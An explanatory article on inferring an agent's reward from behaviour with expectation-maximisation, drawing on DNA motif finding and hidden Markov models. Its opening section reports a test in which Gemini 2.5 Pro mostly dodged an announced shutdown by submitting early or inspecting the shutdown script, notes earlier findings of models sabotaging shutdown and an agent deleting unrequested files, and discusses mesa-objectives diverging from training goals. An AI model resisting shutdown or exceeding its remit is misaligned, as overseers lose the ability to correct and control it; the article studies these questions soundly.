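# Inferring an AI agent's reward from its behaviour with expectation-maximisation, and where non-identifiability defeats it

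## What is hidden when we infer an agent's reward from its behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function, a numerical score for what happens, from an agent's observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the inverse problem to 1964, when the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether the cost an optimal controller minimises can be inferred from its behaviour. Economists also estimate people's preferences from sequences of choices, which they call dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields arrived at much the same equations. Expectation-maximisation (EM) is an algorithm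 for fitting a statistical model when part of the data is missing. Biologists, for example, use it to find recurring motifs in DNA. Adapting EM to IRL requires identifying which part of the problem counts as missing data.

In one logged test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model from 2025, a user asks the model to work through some maths problems by repeatedly calling a script, and to submit all the answers at the end. The model can run commands on a computer. The third call returns a problem and a notice that the next call will shut the machine down. The model may then try to submit its answers early, save its results, or open the shutdown script and read it. It went straight on to the next call, as instructed, in only 7% of 1,000 runs. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports these results. Its setting is adapted from Palisade Research, which had earlier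 found models sabotaging their own shutdown.

The model may have been trying to stay switched on, or it may have been trying to finish its maths, with the shutdown in the way. Google DeepMind favours the second explanation. The 7% fits both, so the team's case rests on the model's written reasoning and on fresh runs under altered instructions. When the instructions put shutdown ahead of every other instruction, the model complied in all 1,000 runs, even when the notice added that a newer model would replace it. One commenter on the post objected that a model that resists shutdown because it blocks its task is already reasoning in the way people worry about, and may simply rank explicit instructions higher. The team grants that the model could still have a mild preference for self-preservation.

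The behaviour may also come from plain error. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of reported incidents, gives the example of a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete, which could come from a conflicting objective or from misreading the request. *Model Incrimination* also starts from the problem that confusion can produce a concerning action. There is usually no ground truth about motive to check an explanation against. Aditya and Gerson investigated several such cases in *Why did my model do that* and often had to rely on agreement between different methods instead.

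### From reward to behaviour

To infer reward from actions, an observer needs a model of how reward produces actions. The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states $s$, actions $a$, transition probabilities $T(s'|s,a)$ to the next state, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state, and a trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions. In the shutdown log, the state is the whole transcript so far and the action is the next command. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, use smaller steps. They treat the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of one) as the action, so a transition just appends the token. Every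 component of the MDP except the reward is then easy to specify.

The obvious assumption, that the agent always takes the best action, works badly. As Cao and colleagues point out, a constant reward makes every action optimal and so accounts for any log whatever. A strictly optimal agent would also never slip, and real agents do. Most IRL work therefore assumes a soft-optimal policy, which favours actions of higher long-run value but still takes the others sometimes:

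$$V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda},\quad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,V(s'),\quad \pi(a|s)=e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of taking action $a$ now and acting soft-optimally afterwards, and $V(s)$ is a softened maximum over the actions. The first two equations together are the soft Bellman equation, and the third turns values into action probabilities. The temperature $\lambda$ sets how random the policy is. If two actions have values 2 and 1, then at $\lambda=1$ the agent takes the better one with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1)\approx 0.73$. That probability is 0.88 at $\lambda=0.5$ and 0.55 at $\lambda=5$.

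*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) gives two standard explanations for the formula. In the first, the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness. In the second, which economists use, the agent optimises exactly, but the value of each action includes a small shock that the agent can see and the observer can't. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve, averaging over them gives the same probabilities. Many writers call such an agent Boltzmann-rational, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reserves that name for a closely related agent that applies the same exponential rule to ordinary optimal values.

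If we group everything the model did in the shutdown log other than comply into a single action, the model took that action 93% of the time. Inverting the formula shows that the action's value exceeded that of complying by $\lambda\log(0.93/0.07)$, or about 2.6 times the temperature. With only two actions to compare, this gap is all we can infer from the choice frequencies at this point in the log. It could come from reward for handing in answers or from the prospect of staying switched on.

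### Reward as a parameter

IRL usually takes the form of maximum likelihood: choose the reward under which the observed actions are most probable. Writing $\pi_r$ for the soft-optimal policy under a candidate reward $r$, the estimate is

$$\hat r=\arg\max_r\sum_i\sum_t\log\pi_r(a_{i,t}\,|\,s_{i,t}),$$

where $i$ runs over trajectories and $t$ over steps. To score a candidate, one solves the soft Bellman equation, reads off the probability of each action in the log, and adds up the logarithms. Then one adjusts the candidate and repeats.

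Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, do this by gradient ascent, with a slightly different softened maximum. They write the reward as a weighted sum of known features, so only the weights need fitting. In their example, an agent walks one path to the goal on a five-by-five grid without stepping in any of the puddles. The fitted weights put the goal highest and puddles below bare ground. But the agent may have been indifferent to puddles and taken, from many equally short paths, one that happened to miss them. Maximum likelihood fitting would still penalise puddles, because doing so makes paths through them less probable and the observed path more probable.

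If a single agent with one fixed reward produced every trajectory and the log is complete, the reward is unknown but no data are missing. The reward weights are parameters, unknowns that stay the same throughout the log. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that varies from case to case, such as the goal behind a given trajectory. EM alternates between estimating the probabilities of the latent variables' possible values and refitting the parameters using those probabilities. With one agent and one reward, there are no latent variables to estimate, so EM reduces to the ordinary likelihood fit just described.

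The economists' shocks are unobserved and vary from choice to choice, but the softmax formula already averages over them exactly, so EM is not needed to handle them. In a Bayesian view, the reward itself can also be treated as a random draw from a population of rewards. But a single agent provides only one draw, and calling its reward latent adds no information about the reward or the population.

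A log of an agent's behaviour may mix several goals. In an example from Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, a driver may go carefully to the shops one day and rush to a meeting the next. If each trip were labelled with its purpose, the observer could fit one reward per purpose. Usually the trips are unlabelled, so the missing labels are latent variables, one for each trajectory. If the agent can also change its goal partway through a trajectory, every time step needs a label, and the model needs a rule for how goals change.

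Parts of the record may be missing too. In *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data*, Bogert, Lin and colleagues simulate a drone that follows a fugitive across a grid of sectors, some of which have trees that hide the fugitive's moves. They also filmed people sorting balls, some hard and some made of soft clay. The cameras captured the movements but not the force of the grip, which a robot would need to learn to avoid squashing the clay. The timing gives a clue to the force, because a gentle grab takes longer. The person sorting has a single reward here, and the latent variable is the force, which is part of an action.

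In all these cases, the reward weights are parameters, not hidden variables. EM fills in labels or unseen moves, then fits rewards to the completed data by ordinary IRL. An incomplete log never contains more information than the complete one, so if two rewards would fit the complete log equally well, EM cannot distinguish between them using the incomplete log.

### What unlimited data would settle

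A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it, and partially identifiable if such data would only narrow it down to a known set of alternatives. Cao and colleagues split IRL into two steps, estimating the policy and then inferring the reward from it. In principle, we can estimate the policy by counting, because if the agent keeps returning to every state, the share of visits on which it takes each action converges to the true probability. Further counting doesn't help with inferring the reward from the policy.

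Skalse and Abate treat a behavioural model, such as soft optimality, as a function $f$ that takes a reward and returns a policy. An observer with infinite data knows $f(R^*)$ exactly, where $R^*$ is the true reward, but may still infer any reward $R$ with $f(R)=f(R^*)$. The function thus groups together rewards that produce the same policy, and behaviour reveals only which group contains $R^*$.

In the equations above, doubling every reward and the temperature also doubles all the values, so the exponent $(Q-V)/\lambda$ and every action probability stay the same. Behaviour therefore can't distinguish an agent with small rewards and a low temperature from one with proportionally larger rewards and a higher temperature. Following the usual practice, van der Laan and colleagues fix the temperature at 1 and state rewards in the resulting units, but this convention leaves the agent's actual temperature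 unknown. Potential shaping, which uses any function of the state to change the reward without changing the policy, produces a larger family of rewards that behaviour can't distinguish.

Different rewards can explain the same behaviour, and how much this matters depends on what the inferred reward is used for. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips in Google Maps, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Travellers benefit from those routes even if another reward would have produced the same advice. But to find out whether an AI agent was trying to avoid shutdown, we need to identify the agent's own reward.

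Other problems are easily mistaken for non-identifiability. In the puddle grid, the problem is mostly too little data. With a thousand walks instead of one, an agent indifferent to puddles would regularly step in them, and the fitted penalty on puddles would shrink towards zero.

Poor optimisation is a separate problem. The likelihood can have many local peaks, and EM climbs whichever one it starts near. *LiMIIRL* (2021), which proposes a better starting point for logs with several intentions, reports that EM tends to stop at solutions with good likelihood but poor rewards. This can have more than one cause. If a restart from elsewhere reaches a clearly higher likelihood, the search had failed, and more computing helps. If several restarts reach the same maximum likelihood with different rewards, the data do not distinguish those rewards, and no optimiser will. When the log is short, more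 data of the same kind may still distinguish them. The rewards are non-identifiable if neither more computing nor more such data would help.

### Three meanings of "what a model optimises"

Even if we could identify a reward perfectly, we would still not know what it represents. The training reward is the signal developers used to train the model. The pursued objective is what the model is trying to bring about, if anything. The inferred reward is what an IRL method fits to the model's behaviour. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) makes nearly the same distinctions, using the terms base objective, mesa-objective and behavioural objective respectively. It defines the behavioural objective as what perfect IRL would recover, but this does not specify a unique objective when several rewards fit the behaviour equally well.

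With one added detail, their example distinguishes all three. Developers train an agent in mazes and reward it for reaching a door. Every door in training happens to be red, and the agent learns to seek out red things. Suppose that every door is also against the east wall, and that an observer has a log of only the agent's positions, without colours or doors. The observer infers a reward for reaching the east wall, which predicts the log very well. The training reward is then for reaching doors, the agent's objective is to reach red things, and the inferred reward is for reaching the east wall. All three lead to the same behaviour in the training mazes. But in a maze with a blue door to the west and a red ball in the middle, the agent walks to the ball, which no one would expect from either the training reward or the inferred one.

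A fitted reward is not by itself evidence that a system has a goal. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without trying to. One can still write down a reward it maximises: 1 for doing what a bottle cap does, 0 otherwise. They count a system as optimising only if it internally searches through options and scores them against an objective, and its inputs and outputs need not reveal whether it does. They say they are unsure whether search is the right criterion. Under a looser one, behaviour that stays coherent across many unfamiliar situations might be enough to credit a model with a goal, but a log from a single setting, like the 1,000 interrupted maths sessions, would still be far from enough.

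## How does expectation-maximisation find hidden motifs and states in sequences?

When we use EM to search DNA, the latent variables are positions in a sequence and the parameters are letter frequencies, so we can do each step by hand. To switch on a gene, a cell often needs a protein called a transcription factor to attach to the DNA nearby. Each factor attaches at short sites, usually 6 to 20 letters long, that are similar but not identical. Biologists call the shared pattern a motif. They may have a set of sequences that one factor binds without knowing where the site is in each sequence or what the motif looks like. Knowing either would make the other easy to estimate.

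### The model and the two steps

Fan, Yuan and Liu (2010), in *The EM Algorithm and the Rise of Computational Biology*, set out the standard model. A position weight matrix gives the probability $\theta_j(a)$ of each letter $a$ at each position $j$ of a motif of width $w$. Letters outside the site come from a background distribution $\theta_0$, which is the same everywhere. In the simplest version, every sequence contains exactly one site, and all starting positions are equally likely beforehand. If the site in sequence $Y_k$ starts at position $l$, the probability of the whole sequence is

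$$P(Y_k\,|\,l,\theta)=\prod_{j=1}^{w}\theta_j(Y_{k,\,l+j-1})\prod_{i\ \text{outside the site}}\theta_0(Y_{k,i}).$$

The E-step holds the parameters fixed and computes the responsibility of each possible start, which is the probability that the site begins there:

$$r_{k,l}=\frac{P(Y_k\,|\,l,\theta)}{\sum_{l'}P(Y_k\,|\,l',\theta)}.$$

The M-step holds the responsibilities fixed and re-estimates the matrix. If we knew the starts, we would line up the sites and count how often each letter occurs in each column. As we have only probabilities, each window of width $w$ counts as a fraction of a site, equal to its responsibility:

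$$\theta_j^{\text{new}}(a)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sum_{l} r_{k,l}\,[\,Y_{k,\,l+j-1}=a\,],$$

where $K$ is the number of sequences and the bracket is 1 if the letter there is $a$ and 0 otherwise. The letters left over give the new background in the same way. The two steps then alternate until the matrix barely changes.

Fan and colleagues trace this kind of calculation to 1926, when McKendrick fitted a model to data on a cholera outbreak. Dempster, Laird and Rubin named the method and gave it its general form in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm* (1977).

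### One iteration by hand

We can look for a motif of width 2 in the sequences GACG, TTAC and ACGT, with the background probability fixed at 0.25 for each letter. The two letters outside the window contribute the same factor wherever the window lies, so the background cancels out of the responsibilities.

EM needs a first guess at the matrix, called a seed. A seed built from AC gives probability 0.7 to A in the first position and to C in the second, and 0.1 to every other letter. The window AC then scores $0.7\times0.7=0.49$. Every other window scores $0.1\times0.1=0.01$, because none has A first or C second. The table also shows the E-step for a seed built the same way from CG.

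| Sequence | Window | Score, seed AC | Responsibility, seed AC | Score, seed CG | Responsibility, seed CG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GACG | GA | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| GACG | AC | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| GACG | CG | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| TTAC | TT | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| TTAC | TA | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| TTAC | AC | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| ACGT | AC | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
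| ACGT | CG | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| ACGT | GT | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

With the AC seed, the responsibility for AC is $0.49/0.51=0.96$ in every sequence. The M-step averages these responsibilities, so the probabilities of A in the first position and C in the second rise from 0.7 to 0.96, and the probability of every other letter falls from 0.1 to about 0.013. The next E-step raises the responsibility for AC above 0.999.

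The CG seed matches GACG and ACGT just as well, but TTAC contains no CG. Since the model requires a site in every sequence, the E-step splits TTAC's one site equally among its three windows, which all match badly. After the M-step, the probabilities of C and G have fallen from 0.7 to 0.64, and the probability of T in the first position is 0.22. Further iterations converge to a matrix with C (2/3) or T (1/3) in the first position, and G (2/3), A (1/6) or T (1/6) in the second. The three sequences together are about 46 times less probable under this matrix than under the AC solution.

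EM nevertheless stays there, because no small change to the matrix makes the data more probable. Moving probability between A and T in the second position does not change the likelihood, since the window TT gains exactly what TA loses. A better seed leads to a higher likelihood, but only more sequences could break the tie between A and T.

### Why the likelihood never falls

Write $L(\theta)$ for the log-likelihood of the observed sequences, $Y$ for the sequences and $Z$ for the unknown starts. For any particular $Z$, the rules of probability give $\log P(Y|\theta)=\log P(Y,Z|\theta)-\log P(Z|Y,\theta)$. Averaging both sides over $Z$, using the responsibilities computed from the current parameters $\theta^{\text{old}}$, gives

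$$L(\theta)=Q(\theta)-H(\theta),$$

where $Q$ is the average of $\log P(Y,Z|\theta)$ and $H$ is the average of $\log P(Z|Y,\theta)$. The left side doesn't change, because it does not involve $Z$. The gain from one iteration is therefore

$$L(\theta^{\text{new}})-L(\theta^{\text{old}})=\big[Q(\theta^{\text{new}})-Q(\theta^{\text{old}})\big]+\big[H(\theta^{\text{old}})-H(\theta^{\text{new}})\big].$$

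The M-step chooses $\theta^{\text{new}}$ to maximise $Q$, so the first bracket can't be negative. The second can't be negative either, because $H$ averages the logarithm of one distribution over the starts, using weights from another, and by Jensen's inequality this average is highest when the two distributions are the same, as they are at $\theta^{\text{old}}$. In the example, the first iteration from AC makes each sequence 1.8 times more probable. The first iteration from CG makes the three sequences together 1.6 times more probable, even though it leads to the worse solution.

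The proof requires only that $Q$ does not decrease. Dempster and colleagues call any procedure that meets this weaker condition a generalised EM algorithm, and it has the same guarantee. This is useful when the M-step has no exact solution and a few steps of numerical search must replace it.

EM never lowers the likelihood, but it may not reach the global maximum. Under mild conditions it converges to a local maximum or, occasionally, to a saddle point, where the likelihood is flat but not at a peak. In Dempster and colleagues' first example, which estimates a genetic proportion from counts of 197 animals, each iteration removes about 87% of the remaining error, and eight iterations are plenty. But Fan and colleagues warn that convergence can be very slow when a large share of the information is missing.

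### From one motif to several

Lawrence and Reilly brought EM to motif finding in 1990, using the model with one site per sequence. Bailey and Elkan describe several limitations of this method in *Unsupervised Learning of Multiple Motifs in Biopolymers Using Expectation Maximization* (1995). It had no rule for choosing seeds or for deciding when to stop trying new ones. Sequences without a site distorted the matrix, as TTAC did above, and the search ended after one motif. Bailey and Elkan's program MEME, introduced in *Fitting a mixture model by expectation maximization to discover motifs in biopolymers* (1994), addresses all of these limitations.

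MEME takes its seeds from windows in the sequences, because the true sites are among those windows and at least one should be close to the motif. In the 1995 experiments, the seed's letter at each position got probability 0.5 and the other three got about 0.17 each, though values from 0.4 to 0.8 for the seed's letter worked about equally well. A probability of 1 would fail because any window that differed from the seed by even one letter would get zero responsibility, and the M-step would return the seed unchanged. Running EM to the end from every window would take too long, so MEME runs one iteration from each, compares the likelihoods, and continues only from the best. On the three toy sequences, this procedure picks AC.

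The program also doesn't require exactly one site per sequence. The 1994 version treats every window as a draw from either the motif or the background, so a sequence may contain no sites, one or several. *The value of prior knowledge in discovering motifs with MEME* (Bailey and Elkan, 1995) adds a model in which each sequence has at most one site. Suppose we use that model on the toy sequences, with a 50% prior probability that each sequence has no site. Under the CG seed, the E-step now gives TTAC an 86% chance of having no site, so TTAC contributes 0.14 of a site to the matrix instead of a whole one.

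Bailey and Elkan tested how much this matters on 16 DNA sequences from the bacterium *E. coli* that were thought to contain sites for a protein called LexA. They mixed in random sequences with no sites. When MEME had to assume one site per sequence, it learned an off-centre motif with more than 20 random sequences and failed to find the motif with more than 60. Without that requirement, it still found the right motif with 80. For this test they gave MEME a rough total number of sites, but other experiments showed that this number need not be accurate.

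To find further motifs, MEME probabilistically erases the ones it has found and starts again. Each position in the data has a weight, initially 1, and after each pass MEME multiplies the weight by the probability that the position is not part of the motif just found. Positions that clearly belong to a site then have almost no weight, while doubtful ones keep most of theirs. Bailey and Elkan tried this on a mixture of the LexA sequences and 18 others with sites for a second protein, CRP. The first pass found the LexA motif and the second found the CRP motif. Erasing was necessary because LexA sites are much more alike than CRP sites, so even a bad model of LexA could have about the same likelihood as the best model of CRP.

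MEME made five passes, and the last three returned motifs of unknown significance. EM always returns a matrix, even when the sequences contain nothing else to find. The number of motifs also depends on what the model can represent. In 231 *E. coli* promoters, the regions where the copying of a gene begins, MEME's first two passes found the two ends of a single promoter pattern as separate motifs, because the pattern has a gap of variable length in the middle that MEME's fixed-width matrix can't represent.

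### Hidden states that change along a sequence

The simplest motif model has one latent variable per sequence, while a hidden Markov model has one at every step. The system is in one of $N$ hidden states, moves from state $i$ to state $j$ with probability $a_{ij}$, and in state $j$ produces the observation $y$ with probability $b_j(y)$. Churchill used such a model in 1989 to divide DNA into regions with different letter compositions. EM for these models is called the Baum-Welch algorithm. Dempster and colleagues cite a 1970 paper by Baum and others as a forerunner of their general theory.

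The E-step looks much harder here. With two states and 100 letters there are more than $10^{30}$ possible paths through the states, and the responsibilities have to take account of them all. Two passes through the sequence are enough, however. The forward pass computes $\alpha_t(i)$, the probability of the observations up to step $t$ together with being in state $i$ at that step. The backward pass computes $\beta_t(i)$, the probability of all the later observations given state $i$ at step $t$:

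$$\alpha_{t+1}(j)=\sum_i\alpha_t(i)\,a_{ij}\,b_j(y_{t+1}),\qquad \beta_t(i)=\sum_j a_{ij}\,b_j(y_{t+1})\,\beta_{t+1}(j).$$

Each step reuses the sums from the step next to it, so the work grows with the length of the sequence and the square of the number of states, not with the number of paths. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois give the resulting responsibilities for states and for transitions:

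$$\gamma_t(i)=\frac{\alpha_t(i)\,\beta_t(i)}{\sum_k\alpha_t(k)\,\beta_t(k)},\qquad \xi_t(i,j)=\frac{\alpha_t(i)\,a_{ij}\,b_j(y_{t+1})\,\beta_{t+1}(j)}{\sum_k\sum_m\alpha_t(k)\,a_{km}\,b_m(y_{t+1})\,\beta_{t+1}(m)}.$$

Suppose each letter of a DNA sequence comes from either a GC-rich region, where 80% of letters are G or C, or an AT-rich region, where 20% are. The two states are equally likely at the start, and the state stays the same from one letter to the next with probability 0.9. We observe G, A, G and want to know the state at the middle letter. The A alone gives a 20% chance that this state is GC-rich. The forward pass adds the evidence of the first G and raises the chance to 42%. The backward pass adds the second G, which brings the responsibility of the GC-rich state to 67%. The A is now most likely a stray letter in a GC-rich region.

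The M-step is again a matter of counting. The new $a_{ij}$ is the expected number of moves from $i$ to $j$ divided by the expected number of moves out of $i$. The new $b_j(y)$ is the fraction of steps in state $j$ at which $y$ appeared, with each step weighted by state $j$'s responsibility for it.

A motif finder can itself be a hidden Markov model, with the motif as one of the outputs the model may produce at any point. *PhyME*, which searches for motifs in matching sequences from related species, works this way and trains its model by Baum-Welch. In the M-step, the program has to solve a set of equations numerically for each column of the matrix, rather than simply counting.

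Like the motif version, Baum-Welch can stop at a local maximum of the likelihood. *The Hidden Markov Ising Model with Exogenous Covariates* (2026) extends it to a newer kind of model and still guarantees only a local maximum. The usual remedy is still to try several starting points. *The Statistical Geometry of Latent Recovery in Hidden Markov Models* (2026) uses four for each fit in its experiments and keeps the result with the highest likelihood, but notes that its stopping rules do not guarantee that this is the global maximum.

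### Why EM suits this problem

The M-step in motif finding is simple. Once we know where the sites are, we count the letters in each column and record their frequencies in the matrix. The hard part is locating the sites. EM can do that with enough sequences and a good seed, provided that the motif differs enough from the background for the mixture to be identifiable.

Inferring why a protein prefers certain letters takes a further step. van Nimwegen (2007), in *Finding regulatory elements and regulatory motifs*, derives the weight matrix from the energy with which the protein binds to DNA. If each letter contributes separately to the binding energy, and $E_j(a)$ is the contribution of letter $a$ at position $j$ (higher for stronger binding), then

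$$\theta_j(a)=\frac{e^{\lambda E_j(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\lambda E_j(a')}}.$$

This has the same form as the soft-optimal policy, with energy in place of value and $\lambda$ as the inverse of a temperature. As with rewards and temperature, the frequencies do not determine the scale of the energies. Adding a constant to all the energies in a column also leaves the frequencies unchanged. But researchers can measure in the laboratory how strongly a protein binds to a given piece of DNA. Van Nimwegen reports that such measurements have shown that the contributions of separate letters are not always additive, though the deviations are typically small.

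Laboratory work can also check the sites themselves. Experiments had already confirmed 18 of the CRP sites and 11 of the LexA sites in Bailey and Elkan's test data by showing that the bound protein shields the DNA there from an enzyme that cuts it. MEME gave nearly all the known LexA sites a high probability, but gave only eight of the 24 known CRP sites a probability above 0.99. Earlier researchers had apparently assigned one site to LexA, but it scored about 16 under the CRP model and less than 1 under the LexA model. Bailey and Elkan concluded that it was probably a CRP site, and a binding experiment could settle the question.

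*Protein Modeling Using Hidden Markov Models* (1992) reports a similar check on proteins. It fitted a model to 400 unaligned sequences of globins, the family that includes haemoglobin, without using information about their shape. The model's alignment of those sequences and 225 others almost exactly matched the alignment based on their known three-dimensional structures.

Such checks are needed because the sequences alone often don't single out the right motif. Bailey, Bodén and colleagues (2010), in *The value of position-specific priors in motif discovery using MEME*, note that real motifs may look no different from patterns that arise by chance. They kept the EM algorithm but replaced its assumption that a motif is equally likely to start at any position with one based on outside evidence about whether related species share the same stretch of DNA and whether it also turns up in sequences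 the protein does not bind. Across 156 yeast datasets, this change more than doubled the number in which MEME found the correct motif.

Vorontsov, Kozin and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-platform motif discovery and benchmarking*, tested motifs for human transcription factors on a much larger scale, using 4,237 experiments on 394 proteins, five laboratory methods and ten motif-finding tools, including MEME. They could learn a motif from one kind of experiment and test how well it predicted binding in another. When a tool reported several motifs, the first on its list did best in these tests about 75% of the time. In the other cases, the top motif may belong to a partner protein that binds alongside the one under study, or may be an artefact of the experiment. Neither is likely to score well across different laboratory methods.

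## How is the same algorithm made to infer rewards?

A biologist running MEME has a set of sequences and suspects that a few unknown patterns recur in them. Similarly, an observer inferring rewards has a set of unlabelled trajectories and suspects that a few unknown goals produced them. Most parts of the motif model have a direct counterpart in reward inference.

| Motif discovery | Reward inference |
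|---|---|
| DNA sequence | Trajectory |
| Motif | Intention (one of a finite set of reward functions) |
| Start position of the site | Intention label of the trajectory |
| Column of the weight matrix | State |
| Letter frequencies in that column | Action probabilities in that state |
| M-step: count letters | M-step: find a reward that makes the actions probable |

The latent variable is now which pattern applies to a sequence, rather than where the pattern starts. The E-step works the same way.

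The M-step differs from the one in motif discovery, where each column of a weight matrix is free, so the frequencies in one column don't constrain those in the next. The action probabilities of an agent with a goal are linked, because how often it turns left in one place depends on what it can reach by going left and on what it will do when it gets there. Computing action probabilities from reward weights means solving the soft Bellman equation, which is a planning problem. Motif discovery has no such step. Van Nimwegen's binding energies also turn into letter frequencies through an exponential, but each column has its own energies.

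The planning step affects the fit only when the reward has fewer degrees of freedom than the policy, for example when it is a weighted sum of a few features that recur across many states. The agent's actions in one corner of a grid then constrain the policy that can be fitted in another. If the reward can be any function of state and action, any policy that gives every action nonzero probability is soft-optimal for at least one reward, namely $r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)$. With that reward all the state values are zero, and the agent reproduces $\pi$ exactly. The M-step could therefore skip planning, estimate the policy by counting actions in each state, and compute this reward from it at the end, but the reward would contain no information beyond the policy itself.

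### One reward per cluster

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues assume $K$ intentions. Intention $k$ has reward weights $\theta_k$ and produces a share $\rho_k$ of the trajectories. The probability of a trajectory under intention $k$ is a product of the starting state's probability, the action probabilities and the transition probabilities. Only the action probabilities depend on $k$, so the rest cancels, and the responsibility of intention $k$ for trajectory $i$ is

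$$z_{ik}=\frac{\rho_k\prod_t\pi_{\theta_k}(a_{i,t}|s_{i,t})}{\sum_j\rho_j\prod_t\pi_{\theta_j}(a_{i,t}|s_{i,t})}.$$

The cancellation assumes that the starting state is independent of the intention. If a driver's shopping trips tend to start from home and rushed trips from the office, that assumption fails, and the shares have to depend on the starting state.

The M-step maximises the average log-probability of the trajectories together with their labels:

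$$Q=\sum_i\sum_k z_{ik}\log\rho_k+\sum_i\sum_k z_{ik}\sum_t\log\pi_{\theta_k}(a_{i,t}|s_{i,t}).$$

The first term depends only on the shares and is largest at $\rho_k=\frac1N\sum_i z_{ik}$, where $N$ is the number of trajectories. The second term splits into $K$ separate single-agent maximum-likelihood IRL problems, in which each trajectory's log-likelihood is multiplied by its responsibility. Any program that fits one agent's reward by maximum likelihood can do this part of the M-step if it accepts trajectory weights.

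Babeş-Vroman and colleagues do each fit by gradient ascent, with a temperature of 2 and 100 rounds of value iteration (repeated updating of the action values) for every candidate reward. Gradient ascent may not reach the best weights, but as with any generalised EM algorithm, the likelihood can't fall if each fit's final weights score at least as well as the current ones. Starting each fit from the current weights is the easy way to ensure this. The published pseudocode starts each fit from random weights, which doesn't ensure it.

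### Four trajectories by hand

The smallest useful case has one state and two actions, A and B, both of which lead back to it. The future is the same whatever the agent does, so the actions differ in value only by their difference in reward. The M-step therefore reduces to counting. The observer has four trajectories, AAAA, AAAB, ABBB and BBBB, and assumes there are two equally common types of agent. The observer starts by guessing that type 1 chooses A with probability 0.7 and type 2 with probability 0.3.

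Type 1 produces AAAA with probability $0.7^4=0.240$ and type 2 with probability $0.3^4=0.008$, so type 1's responsibility for it is 0.97. The same calculation gives 0.84 for AAAB, 0.16 for ABBB and 0.03 for BBBB. These responsibilities sum to 2, which is equivalent to two trajectories, or eight actions. The expected number of As among those actions is $4(0.97)+3(0.84)+1(0.16)=6.56$. Type 1's new probability of A is therefore $6.56/8=0.82$ and, by symmetry, type 2's is 0.18.

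Inverting the soft-optimal formula gives type 1's reward gap:

$$r(A)-r(B)=\lambda\log\frac{0.82}{0.18}\approx1.52\,\lambda.$$

Rewards of 1.52 for A and 0 for B at temperature 1 fit this policy, and so do rewards of 101.52 and 100. Rewards of 15.2 and 0 fit equally well at temperature 10. EM has determined the policy, but not the level or scale of the reward. More iterations settle at a probability of 0.87, which makes the gap between the rewards 1.89 times the temperature, but they still don't determine the level or scale.

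At that point the four trajectories together are about ten times more probable than under a single type that picks A half the time. But if the observer starts both types at 0.5, every responsibility is 0.5, the M-step returns 0.5 for both types, and the estimates never change. EM can't separate two types that start with identical rewards, so the starting guesses have to differ.

### The gridworld and the highway

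Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tested the method on a five-by-five grid with puddles between the start and the goal. One simulated walker always avoided the puddles and the other ignored them. The program received 12 unlabelled walks, five from the first walker and seven from the second, and ran ten EM iterations with five clusters. It assigned all the clear cases to the right walker and split the ambiguous ones between clusters. After one iteration, for instance, EM assigned a probability of 0.3 that one of the second walker's walks belonged to the first walker.

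Three of the five clusters were copies, leaving two distinct policies, which the researchers matched to the two walkers by hand. The test therefore confirms that EM recovered the policies, but it does not check the reward weights against the true ones. The reward had six features, which were indicators for goal, puddle and bare ground and the negation of each. The weights could not have been unique, because raising the weights on a feature and its negation by the same amount at most adds a constant to the reward.

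The second test used a driving simulator with a three-lane highway, an off-road strip on each side and a stream of other cars. One person imitated four drivers. "Safe" avoided collisions and stayed on the road, "Student" avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road, "Demolition" hit every car while staying on the road, and "Nasty" hit every car and didn't mind leaving the road. EM sorted the recordings, each ten seconds to two minutes long, into six clusters. The program then received a new recording of Student and had to drive as Student would want.

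To do so, it computed each cluster's responsibility for the new recording, averaged the cluster rewards in those proportions, and planned for the averaged reward. Judged by Student's reward, this worked much better than learning from the new recording alone, and also better than pooling all the recordings as if one driver had made them. The team also tried seven different IRL methods in the M-step, and the two that maximise a likelihood did best. The theory would suggest this, since a method with a different objective need not increase $Q$.

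The unknown scale can affect what the averaging rule chooses. All the fits assume the same temperature, so a driver who chooses more randomly gets a smaller fitted reward. In the four-trajectory example, suppose type 1 has temperature 1 and type 2 has temperature 2. After the first iteration, type 1's true preference for A is 1.52, and type 2's true preference for B is 3.03. An assistant that thinks the two types equally likely should choose B, but the fitted preferences cancel, so it is indifferent.

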